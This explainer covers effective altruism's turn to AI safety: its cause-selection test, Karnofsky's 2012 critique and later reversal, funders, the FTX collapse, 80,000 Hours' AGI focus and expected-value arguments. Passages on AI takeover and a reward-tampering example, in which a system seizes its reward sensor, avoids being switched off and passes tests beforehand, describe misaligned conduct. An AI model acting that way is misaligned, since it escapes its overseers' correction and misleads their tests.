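# AI safety in effective altruism: timelines, extinction-risk estimates and the shortage of senior mentors

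## What do effective altruism and AI safety mean here?

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then acting on the answers. The name also covers the community that has grown up around the project. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019), one of EA's founders, defines it more strictly as working out "how to maximize the good with a given unit of resources" and using the findings to try to improve the world. As a first approximation that could change, he takes "the good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally.

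The definition of effective altruism does not demand sacrifice, though outsiders often expect it to. Someone who gives away 1% of their income but chooses the recipient with great care is practising effective altruism. MacAskill cites a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders in which 80% wanted to keep any duty of sacrifice out of the definition. Ordinary members seem to feel a stronger sense of duty. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, 56.5% thought of effective altruism as a duty or obligation and 37.7% as an opportunity, although the survey was open to anyone.

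The movement took shape in Oxford between 2009 and 2011. In the United States, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance and found little good data on what charities achieve, had already set up GiveWell in 2007 to research the question full time. In November 2009 MacAskill, Toby Ord and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. Ord, also a philosopher, had calculated that a professor who went on living like a student could pay to cure about 42,000 people of blindness over a career, at roughly £24 each. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, 64 people joined Giving What We Can in its first year. MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, a careers advice project, in February 2011. Later that year the two groups wanted a joint charity so that they could employ staff,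 and seventeen people voted on its name, choosing "Centre for Effective Altruism". Nobody had meant it as a public brand, but people came to call the whole movement "effective altruism".

A cause area is a broad problem to which people can give money or careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Effective altruism in depth* offers five examples that seem to have little in common: pandemics, basic health care in poor countries, AI, factory farming, and better decision-making by governments and funders. Global health appeals to people because the cost of helping is known. Insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average. The case for working on factory farming is that the response is small relative to the problem. Nearly 10 billion land animals a year live and die on American factory farms, and advocacy to end the practice gets $97 million a year. The Centre stresses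 that the list could change, and that a way of thinking unites the movement rather than any particular cause.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

That way of thinking includes a test for choosing between causes. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already attracts. Tractability is how much progress extra money or work would bring. The EA Forum traces the test to Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that later became the funder Coefficient Giving. A pair of diseases from Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* shows how it works:

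- Cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis, but cancer research gets about 100 times as much money.
- Each cancer death therefore attracts some twelve times the research money of a tuberculosis death, so if both diseases are equally tractable, the next dollar probably does more against tuberculosis.

The "if" matters because a problem can be neglected for a good reason, namely that nobody knows what to do about it. Lead poisoning causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, and until 2024 philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it. There are also known ways to reduce it. After the authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

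Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the test into arithmetic in late 2014, defining the factors so that their units cancel:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The terms on the right are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness is why small fields look attractive. A gift of $1 million doubles the resources of a field that has $1 million but adds 0.1% to those of a field that has $1 billion.

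These scores are less exact than they look. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* notes that a narrow problem will tend to beat a broad one ("combating malaria" looks better than "global health"), so people can raise the score of a cause they favour by defining it more narrowly. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score, since it concerns the future. Comparing different benefits, such as a year of healthy life and a small cut in the risk of extinction, also depends heavily on a person's values. This last weakness matters most for AI, where the case rests on how much could be lost and there is no estimate of the cost per life saved. Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to put much more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which favours causes like AI.

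### AI safety

AI safety is technical, policy and organisational work meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Alignment, one part of it, is the problem of getting AI systems to act on human intentions and values even when the systems are more capable than the people in charge of them. Researchers who study present-day harms such as discrimination more often call their field AI ethics, and the two groups have little contact with each other.

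In its strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) names three dangers that people outside the field tend to confuse. The first is misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue their own goals against people's wishes. The extreme case is an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control. The second is misuse, where the system does what its user asks and the user wants to do terrible harm. Here 80,000 Hours is most concerned that AI could help someone design a biological weapon that spreads. The third is an extreme concentration of power, in which a person or small group could use AI to seize lasting, illegitimate power over everyone else. People in the field call this an AI-enabled human takeover. A leader with enough capable machines might need far fewer people to cooperate than a coup normally requires.

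Solving alignment completely would remove only the first danger. It might even worsen the concentration of power, since a perfectly obedient system would help a would-be dictator. Two people who "work on AI safety" may therefore have quite different jobs, one running experiments on models and the other drafting rules about who may control them.

Working on AI safety does not make someone an effective altruist either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was working on the alignment of smarter-than-human AI by 2003, years before effective altruism had a name. Many people in the field today do not identify with the movement. Some came from computer science or national security and were never involved in it, and others have left. In an EA Forum discussion, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), one commenter wrote that they had yet to see a good argument that the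 risk from AI is low, and that they no longer felt like an EA. Effective altruism has no membership roll. People choose whether to identify with it, and a researcher with an established reputation may gain little from doing so.

Many effective altruists do not work on AI at all, and instead fund bednets or campaign to get hens out of cages. The Centre for Effective Altruism counts tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries who apply the movement's ideas, but only a few thousand researchers worldwide, inside or outside the movement, who work on alignment.

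Political attacks have blurred the distinction between effective altruism and AI safety. In September 2026, the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" during an argument about regulating AI. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes such attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit a much broader public anxiety about AI.

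### Existential risk, extinction and disempowerment

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future are a key moral consideration today, or even the most important one. People who accept it are especially concerned about existential risks because a loss of this kind would affect every later generation too.

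Permanent disempowerment is a lasting loss of human control over the future, with or without extinction. The Centre for Effective Altruism compares it to the position of chimpanzees, which are still alive but have very little control over what happens to them. Disempowered people might live comfortably for thousands of years but never again be able to change how their world is run. Whether that would always be a catastrophe is debatable, since some people would find a future tolerable if the AI systems in charge upheld most human values, while others would still consider it a defeat.

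Surveys often combine extinction and disempowerment in a single question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people at a Harvard talk for the probability that AI would cause "extinction or severe disempowerment". Someone who answers 20% might put extinction at 18% or at 2%, so reporting that answer as a 20% chance of extinction would be a mistake.

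Kestin and Soares also asked about "unimpeded AI development", meaning a world where nobody steps in to slow it down. Someone who expects governments to step in could give a high figure for that world and a much lower one for the world they expect. People in the field call all such numbers "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, which makes these differences hard to see. A p(doom) means little without knowing which outcomes it includes, by what date, and on what assumptions about how people respond.

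### AGI and timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do most human work. Asking forecasters about it requires a more exact definition, and definitions vary. The Centre for Effective Altruism describes the goal of the leading AI companies as AI that equals or beats humans "on all tasks". 80,000 Hours means AI that can do the cognitive tasks with the highest economic value, such as scientific research or running a business. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, sets the threshold at AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

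These events could happen years apart. An AI system might be better at physics than every living physicist and still be unable to cut hair or fix a roof, so AI won't meet a definition that includes manual jobs until there are good robots. Two forecasters who agree on everything about the future could therefore give different dates if they were answering different questions.

80,000 Hours writes that AI able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks will probably exist by 2040, "and potentially much sooner". In a note, it explains that it chose a conservative date so that the document would not become outdated. Without that note, readers could mistake 2040 for the organisation's forecast, which it expressly warns against.

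A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI arrives. Reports often give only the median, the year by which the person thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 80% by the end of 2050. A survey would record only 2033, which leaves out how uncertain she is.

Her median is 2033, but she gives that year itself only an 8% chance if she spreads her 40% for 2029 to 2033 evenly. She also sees a 10% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028, before a student who began a doctorate in 2026 could expect to finish it. She leaves a 20% chance that it comes after 2050 or never, which is enough to make a slow, thorough training worth considering. Her distribution is lopsided, with the half after 2033 spread over a much longer period than the half before it.

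If 2028 ends without AGI and she has learned nothing else, she must drop the first 10% and scale up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. Her chance of AGI by 2033 falls from 50% to about 44%, and her median moves to 2036 if she spreads the 30% for 2033 to 2050 evenly over those years. A newspaper could truthfully report that she had pushed her date back by three years, even though she had not changed her mind about anything and had only ruled out a possibility she had allowed for.

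### The main organisations

A few bodies come up again and again in this field.

- 80,000 Hours offers free careers advice, a podcast and a job board, and now concentrates on the risks of advanced AI.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's conferences and online forum, supports hundreds of local groups and makes grants through EA Funds.
- Coefficient Giving, which used the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety; Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its first work in the field to 2015 and puts its giving across all causes, mostly with the money of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, at over $4 billion.
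- MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, runs fellowships, mainly in Berkeley and London, in which newcomers do some weeks or months of AI safety research under a mentor, an experienced researcher who sets their direction and judges their work.
- Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley that houses AI safety researchers and organisations and runs a fellowship of its own, called Astra.
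- Rethink Priorities' *About us* describes a "think-and-do tank", established in 2018, that works on animal welfare, global health and AI among other causes; its staff also work on the EA Survey, a recurring poll of the movement.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and now campaigns for a halt to AI development until someone has solved alignment.

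## How did AI safety become central to effective altruism?

Concern about advanced AI is older than effective altruism, and the two developed in parallel for some years. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that accelerating technology might be bringing humankind to a critical phase, and named machine intelligence and nanotechnology as sources of unprecedented danger. He added that ordinary risk management does not work on such risks. A year later, in *Astronomical Waste*, he made a moral case for the concern, arguing that the future could hold so many people that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should concentrate on reducing existential risk. Some readers thought the essay, at about five pages, was too short to support such a large conclusion.

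Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had already founded the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. According to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the institute's staff had hoped to hasten smarter-than-human AI, but by 2005 they had realised that it could do enormous harm, up to human extinction, and had turned to preventing that harm. A few private donors paid for the work. Yudkowsky's essays on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong attracted a community of "rationalists", people trying to reason more clearly, and many of them later joined effective altruism.

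Holden Karnofsky met people from this circle in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. They told him that reducing existential risk was the best way to do good and that AI was the main risk to work on. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. In the same post he doubted that the Institute was a good place to donate.

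### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Donors kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Institute. In 2012 Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend it. He first summarised the Institute's argument that someone may build an AI vastly more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years. Such an AI would probably pursue some goal as hard as it could, and nobody would be able to stop it. Most possible goals leave out nearly everything humans value, so the Institute argued that theorists needed to work out a safe or "Friendly" goal before anyone built the system.

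Karnofsky thought a "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous too. He put the chance of a catastrophe at over 90% if someone switched one on, even after a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that its goal was safe. He quoted a comment pointing out that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still find mistakes in their proofs that a system is secure, or in their definitions of "secure". Nobody would have decades of practice with an all-powerful AI, and in his experience complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

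He preferred AI that works as a tool. Google Maps scores the possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Software of this kind works in two steps:

1. It calculates which action would do best on some measure, given the data it has.
2. It displays the result in a form that a person can use.

An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so they could build very capable systems that only display their answers, and use those systems to study safety. The Institute seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent. If it encouraged people to build one, it might raise the risk it wanted to lower.

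He also found the scenario too specific because it required a sudden jump from ordinary software to general superintelligence. If specialised programs improved gradually, they might transform the world long before superintelligence arrived, and a theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

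The rest of the post criticised the organisation for having few impressive endorsements, publishing little and rarely testing itself against anything measurable, even though its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational. In 2009 the organisation had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Some supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation because so much was at stake. He rejected this as "Pascal's Mugging", an argument in which a tiny probability of a huge payoff overrides everything else, and noted that Yudkowsky rejected it too.

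The objection to Friendly AI is, if anything, more pessimistic than the Institute was, and it does not imply that advanced AI would be safe. Karnofsky called reducing extinction risks a relatively high-potential cause and suggested that donors who cared about it save their money for future organisations.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, had read a draft and accepted much of the criticism, especially of its past management. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he phoned the Institute's advisers after his appointment, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. The tool proposal met more resistance. One commenter pointed out that people might follow a tool's complicated plan without understanding it, and so do the damage themselves. Another, a systems administrator, said that once a program he has written answers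 a question reliably, he gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. He argued that even if a tool is safer, its owner has an ongoing reason to turn it into an agent.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years later Karnofsky published a summary of his reversal and a much longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts. Hardly any computer scientists endorsed the Institute's arguments, so he inferred that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. His best guess at their counterargument was the difference between tools and agents.

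He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI safety or afraid of looking unserious, but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. GiveWell started a brief investigation in January 2014. By June he suspected that researchers were not working on the problem even though doing so might well help.

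Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines might come to exceed human intelligence and escape human control. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication, thought it a clearer version of what the Institute had been saying for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, agreed that there was a problem in giving machines the right values. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed the book in the academic journal *Futures*. The critics Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and none of the AI researchers among them used his argument about tools. Many of the book's points were apparently new to people in the field.

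The Future of Life Institute's safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 settled the matter for him. He did not read the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, because its wording was broad, but reports from the meeting convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no academic field was responsible for thinking about these risks.

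Most of this evidence was about what experts believed rather than about AI itself. It removed his reason for discounting an argument whose basic logic he had accepted since 2007, but it added little support for that argument. His technical reasons strengthened the argument more. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, made him think that an agent might be easier to build than a tool. Deep learning produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect, which undermined his hope that people would be able to see a tool's reasoning.

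Karnofsky had also changed his opinion of the people involved. He found that some of those he had dismissed, especially Carl Shulman, had investigated the subject carefully. Staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%, not the tiny ones he had expected. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. Karnofsky considered his social circle a relatively minor influence, but readers may reasonably give it more weight because so much of the case rested on whose judgement he trusted.

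### From one funder's bet to a movement's priority

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving) would make AI a major priority. The announcement concerned "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

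He made the case by the movement's usual three criteria:

- **Importance.** Transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe through misuse, or through an accident in which a capable system pursued the wrong goal. Karnofsky thought such an accident fairly unlikely overall, but likely enough to matter given the stakes.
- **Neglectedness.** Only a few organisations worked on reducing the risks, most of them with ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research.
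- **Tractability.** This had long been his biggest reservation, since work on a technology decades away could easily be futile. Conversations with researchers persuaded him that some of the technical problems could be studied already.

One of those problems shows what he had in mind. A reinforcement learning system that plays a video game learns to raise its score. A far more capable system acting in the real world might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, set it to the maximum and then avoid being switched off. It would have succeeded according to the letter of its instructions. It might also pass every test beforehand, because tampering only becomes possible once the system is capable enough and has enough access to the world.

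Karnofsky's team had looked for sceptics before committing itself. It asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not already know well, and got 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than expected, and most of the researchers had spent little time on the question, which fits his view that the field had not examined it. However, a few prominent researchers whom the team suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, so it may have missed the people best placed to change his mind. His reservations included the danger of an "echo chamber" and the worry that publicity would bring premature regulation.

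In September 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate on both AI risk and effective altruist organisations. He now saw effective altruists as Open Philanthropy's natural peer group, partly because they had noticed AI risk early, and the funder began making grants to help the community grow. Much of the money for building the movement therefore came from a funder that had just made AI one of its top priorities. By 2023 it had granted $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI, according to Campos and Schiff, who consider the influence of this money hard to overstate.

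Other parts of the movement were also turning towards AI. At the EA Global conference on Google's California campus in the summer of 2015, Bostrom, Russell and Elon Musk sat on a panel about AI. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. From about 2015 the main organisations also stopped urging people to take well-paid jobs and donate ("earning to give"), partly because billionaires had made money less scarce. Discussion on the EA Forum suggests a link with AI. AI safety needed money less than global development did and needed people with technical skills more, so a movement that asked for careers instead of donations could help it more.

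*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) recounts that around 2016 and 2017 some members complained that the central organisations were dictating priorities that ordinary members did not share. By its account, many of these critics seem to have drifted away after 2018. Such departures would have raised the share of AI safety supporters among those who stayed, even if nobody had changed their mind.

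Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) made the case for a general audience and ranked AI as the greatest existential risk of the coming century. Ord's authorship mattered as much as his argument because readers who knew him as a founder of Giving What We Can now saw him writing about human extinction. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defended longtermism and brought the idea to a much wider public.

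### The FTX collapse and ChatGPT

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Prosecutors soon charged its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud, and a jury convicted him a year later. He had been a respected effective altruist, and his FTX Foundation had been a significant funder of the movement, especially of work on the long-term future. Projects that had counted on its grants lost them. Effective altruists had also come to think of money as plentiful because a few billionaires supplied it. Losing one of them left AI safety more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

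*What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes a pseudonymous critic who warned two months before the collapse that reliance on Bankman-Fried created conflicts of interest, and that an attack on his image could tarnish effective altruism's. The collapse also damaged organisations that had nothing to do with the fraud. 80,000 Hours had interim leadership until January 2024, and in April 2025 it finished separating from Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed both it and the Centre for Effective Altruism. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours hoped the move would bring more "legal, financial, and reputational independence".

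OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed. Until then, most people had never used an AI system that could hold a conversation, and the risks of advanced AI had been a specialist subject. Within about six months, Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause in development, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, had left Google with warnings about the technology. The heads of the leading AI companies had also signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Campos and Schiff describe what followed for people working on extreme risks. Funders rapidly expanded their grants for AI policy in a field that had previously concentrated on technical research. Newcomers arrived in large numbers, and the few existing experts had more requests than they could handle. Some people turned to public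 campaigning.

Effective altruism's reputation fell just as outsiders began to take its most unusual concern, AI risk, seriously. Someone who worried about AI in 2023 could cite Hinton and Bengio and had little need to mention effective altruism. Because the scandal and the growth of outside interest came so close together, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the later distance between AI safety and the movement.

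### 80,000 Hours narrows its work in 2025

In March 2025 80,000 Hours, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced that its new efforts would go into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. AI had headed its list of problems for nine years, but it had gone on producing research and advice about many others. It gave these reasons for the change:

- Companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier.
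- Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so there was a limited period in which to influence them.
- It was well placed to help more people use that period, and did not have enough staff to cover AI safety well while also covering everything else.

80,000 Hours stopped almost all research into careers unconnected with AI and planned no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI. It cut back its work on building the effective altruism community and raised its standard for listing other jobs on its job board. It would keep older articles online but promote them less, and would still publish its general career guide as a book. It asks how much a project would help AI go better, so work on other problems, such as engineered pandemics, could still qualify. It acknowledged that the neglected areas would become more neglected, and called the decision a bet that might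 fail.

The announcement drew a long objection on the EA Forum, where 80,000 Hours (2025) had also posted it. A commenter called Rocky found the new direction valuable but was "deeply saddened" to lose the old organisation. Rocky argued that a careers adviser for many causes, with thirteen years of refinement, a trusted name and a high search ranking, would be very hard to replace, and wanted the AI work to go ahead under a new name while a smaller version of the original carried on. Part of the objection holds even for someone who expects AGI within five years. If AGI is that close, the world needs its experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics doing their best work now, and a website about AI might never have led some of them into those fields.

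A member of staff replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that this would not settle what to do with its existing staff, audience and website, which did not convey how urgent staff thought AI was. The staff member conceded that the change could lose part of the traditional audience, and might even reduce the organisation's influence on AI for that reason, but said that staying broad would mean missing other audiences and giving a misleading picture of what staff believed. Another commenter thought the change was smaller than it looked, since 80,000 Hours had years earlier largely narrowed its work to global catastrophes and the long-term future.

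The early figures on reach favour 80,000 Hours. Its review reports that people spent more than twice as much time with its material in roughly the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024. Most of the rise came from video, however. Rocky's objection was about people who would once have gone into pandemic prevention, and viewing hours do not show whether they still find a way into that field.

In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed the date in the argument from "AGI by 2030" to "within the next decade" but kept the strategy. It explained that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. A delay of a few years weakens the case for dropping everything else immediately, but the other reasons for concentrating on AI do not depend on an exact year.

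### Did the movement move from bednets to AI?

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that effective altruism was concerned with AI and existential risk from the beginning, "hidden in plain sight". On this account, the movement presented global poverty to the public and new recruits while its core discussed the far future, and phrases such as "doing good" covered both. Gleiberman disputes the history journalists often tell, in which the movement changed course when frugal young people who bought bednets for poor families took their logic to an extreme, encountered Silicon Valley money and came to worry about AI.

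Gleiberman spent four years reading the movement's online discussions without taking part, collected over 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them. The dates in these texts are hard to dispute. Ord recalls in *The Precipice* that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003. Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004, and was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when he thought of Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped with its first logo. Beckstead presented himself to the press as a campaigner against poverty while writing a doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future.

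The funding history fits the journalists' version better. GiveWell funded only global health and development before 2014, and the large grants for AI came after Karnofsky changed his mind. In 2012 he published a detailed attack on the leading AI safety organisation. He later explained step by step why he had come round, and he directed the largest funder's turn to AI. Both pieces of writing are difficult to explain if he shared a hidden agenda from the start, because he would have had no reason to publish them.

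Surveys of the movement's members give some support to each side. In the first, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, but 54% supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. MIRI was the fourth most popular charity. Five years later, 22% said they had switched to the long-term future or existential risk since joining, according to the EA Forum. A journalist could call that a change of course, while Gleiberman could call it recruitment working as its designers intended. The figures don't show which is right, because people persuaded by an argument would give the same answers whether or not someone had planned the persuasion.

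Stronger evidence would show what the leaders privately ranked first and what they told outsiders. The most damaging remark in Gleiberman's collection is from Jonas Vollmer, who helped to run a fundraising group called Raising for Effective Giving. He wrote in 2018 that the group prioritised the long-term future, but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". MacAskill said in 2022 that the idea of helping unknown future people had at first left him cold, whereas Gleiberman finds him writing approvingly about existential risk as a cause from 2010. This evidence is weaker, because he could have listed the cause for years before putting it first.

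Gleiberman's argument also depends on identifying effective altruism with its founders, funders and most engaged members, and treating people who care chiefly about poverty as "grassroots" followers on its edge. Under this definition, the sincerity of donors who buy bednets cannot count against the claim that the movement was really about something else. Gleiberman does not accuse anyone of bad faith, and accepts that longtermists sincerely believe they have found the best way to help others.

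A gap between aims and message may have a more innocent explanation. Sebo (2024) suggests that effective altruism is "partly esoteric", meaning that it may achieve more if its followers do not always state it openly. People who want to do the most good often have to work towards nearer goals, and may talk mostly about those. That would explain why a speaker chose bednets as the example, but it would not excuse letting donors wrongly believe that bednets were the priority.

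Effective altruists discussed AI safety publicly from early on, but people who came to the movement through global poverty could still miss the topic or misjudge how seriously others took it. MIRI's staff attended the first EA Summit in 2013, where Karnofsky, the AI safety donor Jaan Tallinn and Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for arguing that the rich must help the distant poor, gave keynote speeches. According to Gleiberman, Singer apparently took the younger philosophers' interest in AI for a thought experiment. Karnofsky had published his 2012 post on LessWrong but not on GiveWell's blog, because he believed that everyone who would be interested would see it on LessWrong. A donor who had come to GiveWell for bednets would probably never have come across it.

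## What argument puts AI risk ahead of other causes?

Effective altruists who put AI first usually defend the choice by comparing expected values. The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million people counts the same as saving a thousand people for certain. The argument can count everyone who might ever live or only people alive now, and the two versions face different objections.

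### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology. By its most cautious estimate, every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses over ten trillion potential lives, which makes faster technology valuable. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people could delay settlement only by years or decades, whereas extinction would lose every potential future life. Since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

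Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, turned this line of thought into a comparison with bednets. Applied to AI, their argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Future people count as much as people alive now, and it is a great loss if good future lives never happen or go badly.
2. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive today.
3. There is a real chance that AI will cause a permanent catastrophe.
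4. Money and work can reduce that chance.
5. The problem is neglected enough that the next dollar still helps a lot.
6. The best option is the one with the highest expected value, even if it will probably make no difference.

If all six are true, the next dollar does more good when it goes to AI risk than when it goes to bednets. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, which they consider highly conservative. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together these figures give a cut in risk of 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. The value of that cut depends on the expected number of future people:

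| Expected future people | Equivalent lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ (humanity stays on Earth, no digital minds) | 100 |

Greaves and MacAskill use a figure of $4,000 per life saved for bednets, or 0.025 lives per $100. Even in the bottom row of the table, the figure for AI work is 4,000 times as high.

If AI systems took over, they might settle the universe themselves, and Greaves and MacAskill think such minds could matter morally. Safety work would then affect how well a huge future population lives, so the argument could persuade even people who see no loss in happy people never coming into existence.

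### Counting only people alive now

On a "person-affecting" view of ethics, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so lives that never begin are no loss. Someone who holds this view can drop the first two premises and apply the other four to the 8.2 billion people alive today. Bostrom also considered this version, in which sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each living person, a loss he put on a similar scale to poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that reducing the risk would be "very important but not completely dominating", unless people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space.

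Suppose a programme would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, from 10% to 9.9%. One thousandth of 8.2 billion is 8.2 million expected lives. If the best health charities save a life for $5,000, they would need $41 billion to save as many, so the programme is the better buy at any price below that. (This is generous to the health charities, since they would probably run out of such cheap opportunities long before spending $41 billion.) The answer moves a great deal with the assumptions:

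| Assumptions | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Expected lives saved | Worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is 10%; programme removes 1% of it | 0.1 | 8.2 million | $41 billion |
| Risk is 1%; programme removes 1% of it | 0.01 | 820,000 | $4.1 billion |
| Risk is 10%; money buys a hundredth of the reduction | 0.001 | 82,000 | $410 million |
| Risk is 1%; money buys a hundredth of the reduction | 0.0001 | 8,200 | $41 million |

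If the risk is only 1% and the programme still cuts it by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit stays at $41 billion. But the programme would then have to remove a tenth of the risk, which is much harder to believe.

Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures instead favor bednets when only present lives count. On their figures, $1 billion lowers extinction risk by 0.001 percentage points, which saves 82,000 present lives at about $12,200 each. Bednets save more than twice as many lives for the same money. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, AI work overtakes bednets only when the risk of extinction exceeds about 0.24%. Many people in the field put the risk far higher, but the longtermist version of the argument could hold even if the risk were much lower than 0.24%.

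The calculation also gives every death the same weight. If a child saved from malaria gains 60 years and the average victim of extinction loses 40, the $41 billion falls to about $27 billion. It counts only deaths, so someone worried about permanent disempowerment would have to decide separately how bad that would be for the survivors.

Bostrom also noticed that if advanced technology could halt ageing, people alive now would gain a lot if it arrived soon. Someone who counts all future generations should still always choose safety over speed, but if only the living count, the risk of a catastrophe must be weighed against the people who would die of old age while waiting. The present-people argument therefore supports paying for safety research more clearly than it supports slowing AI down.

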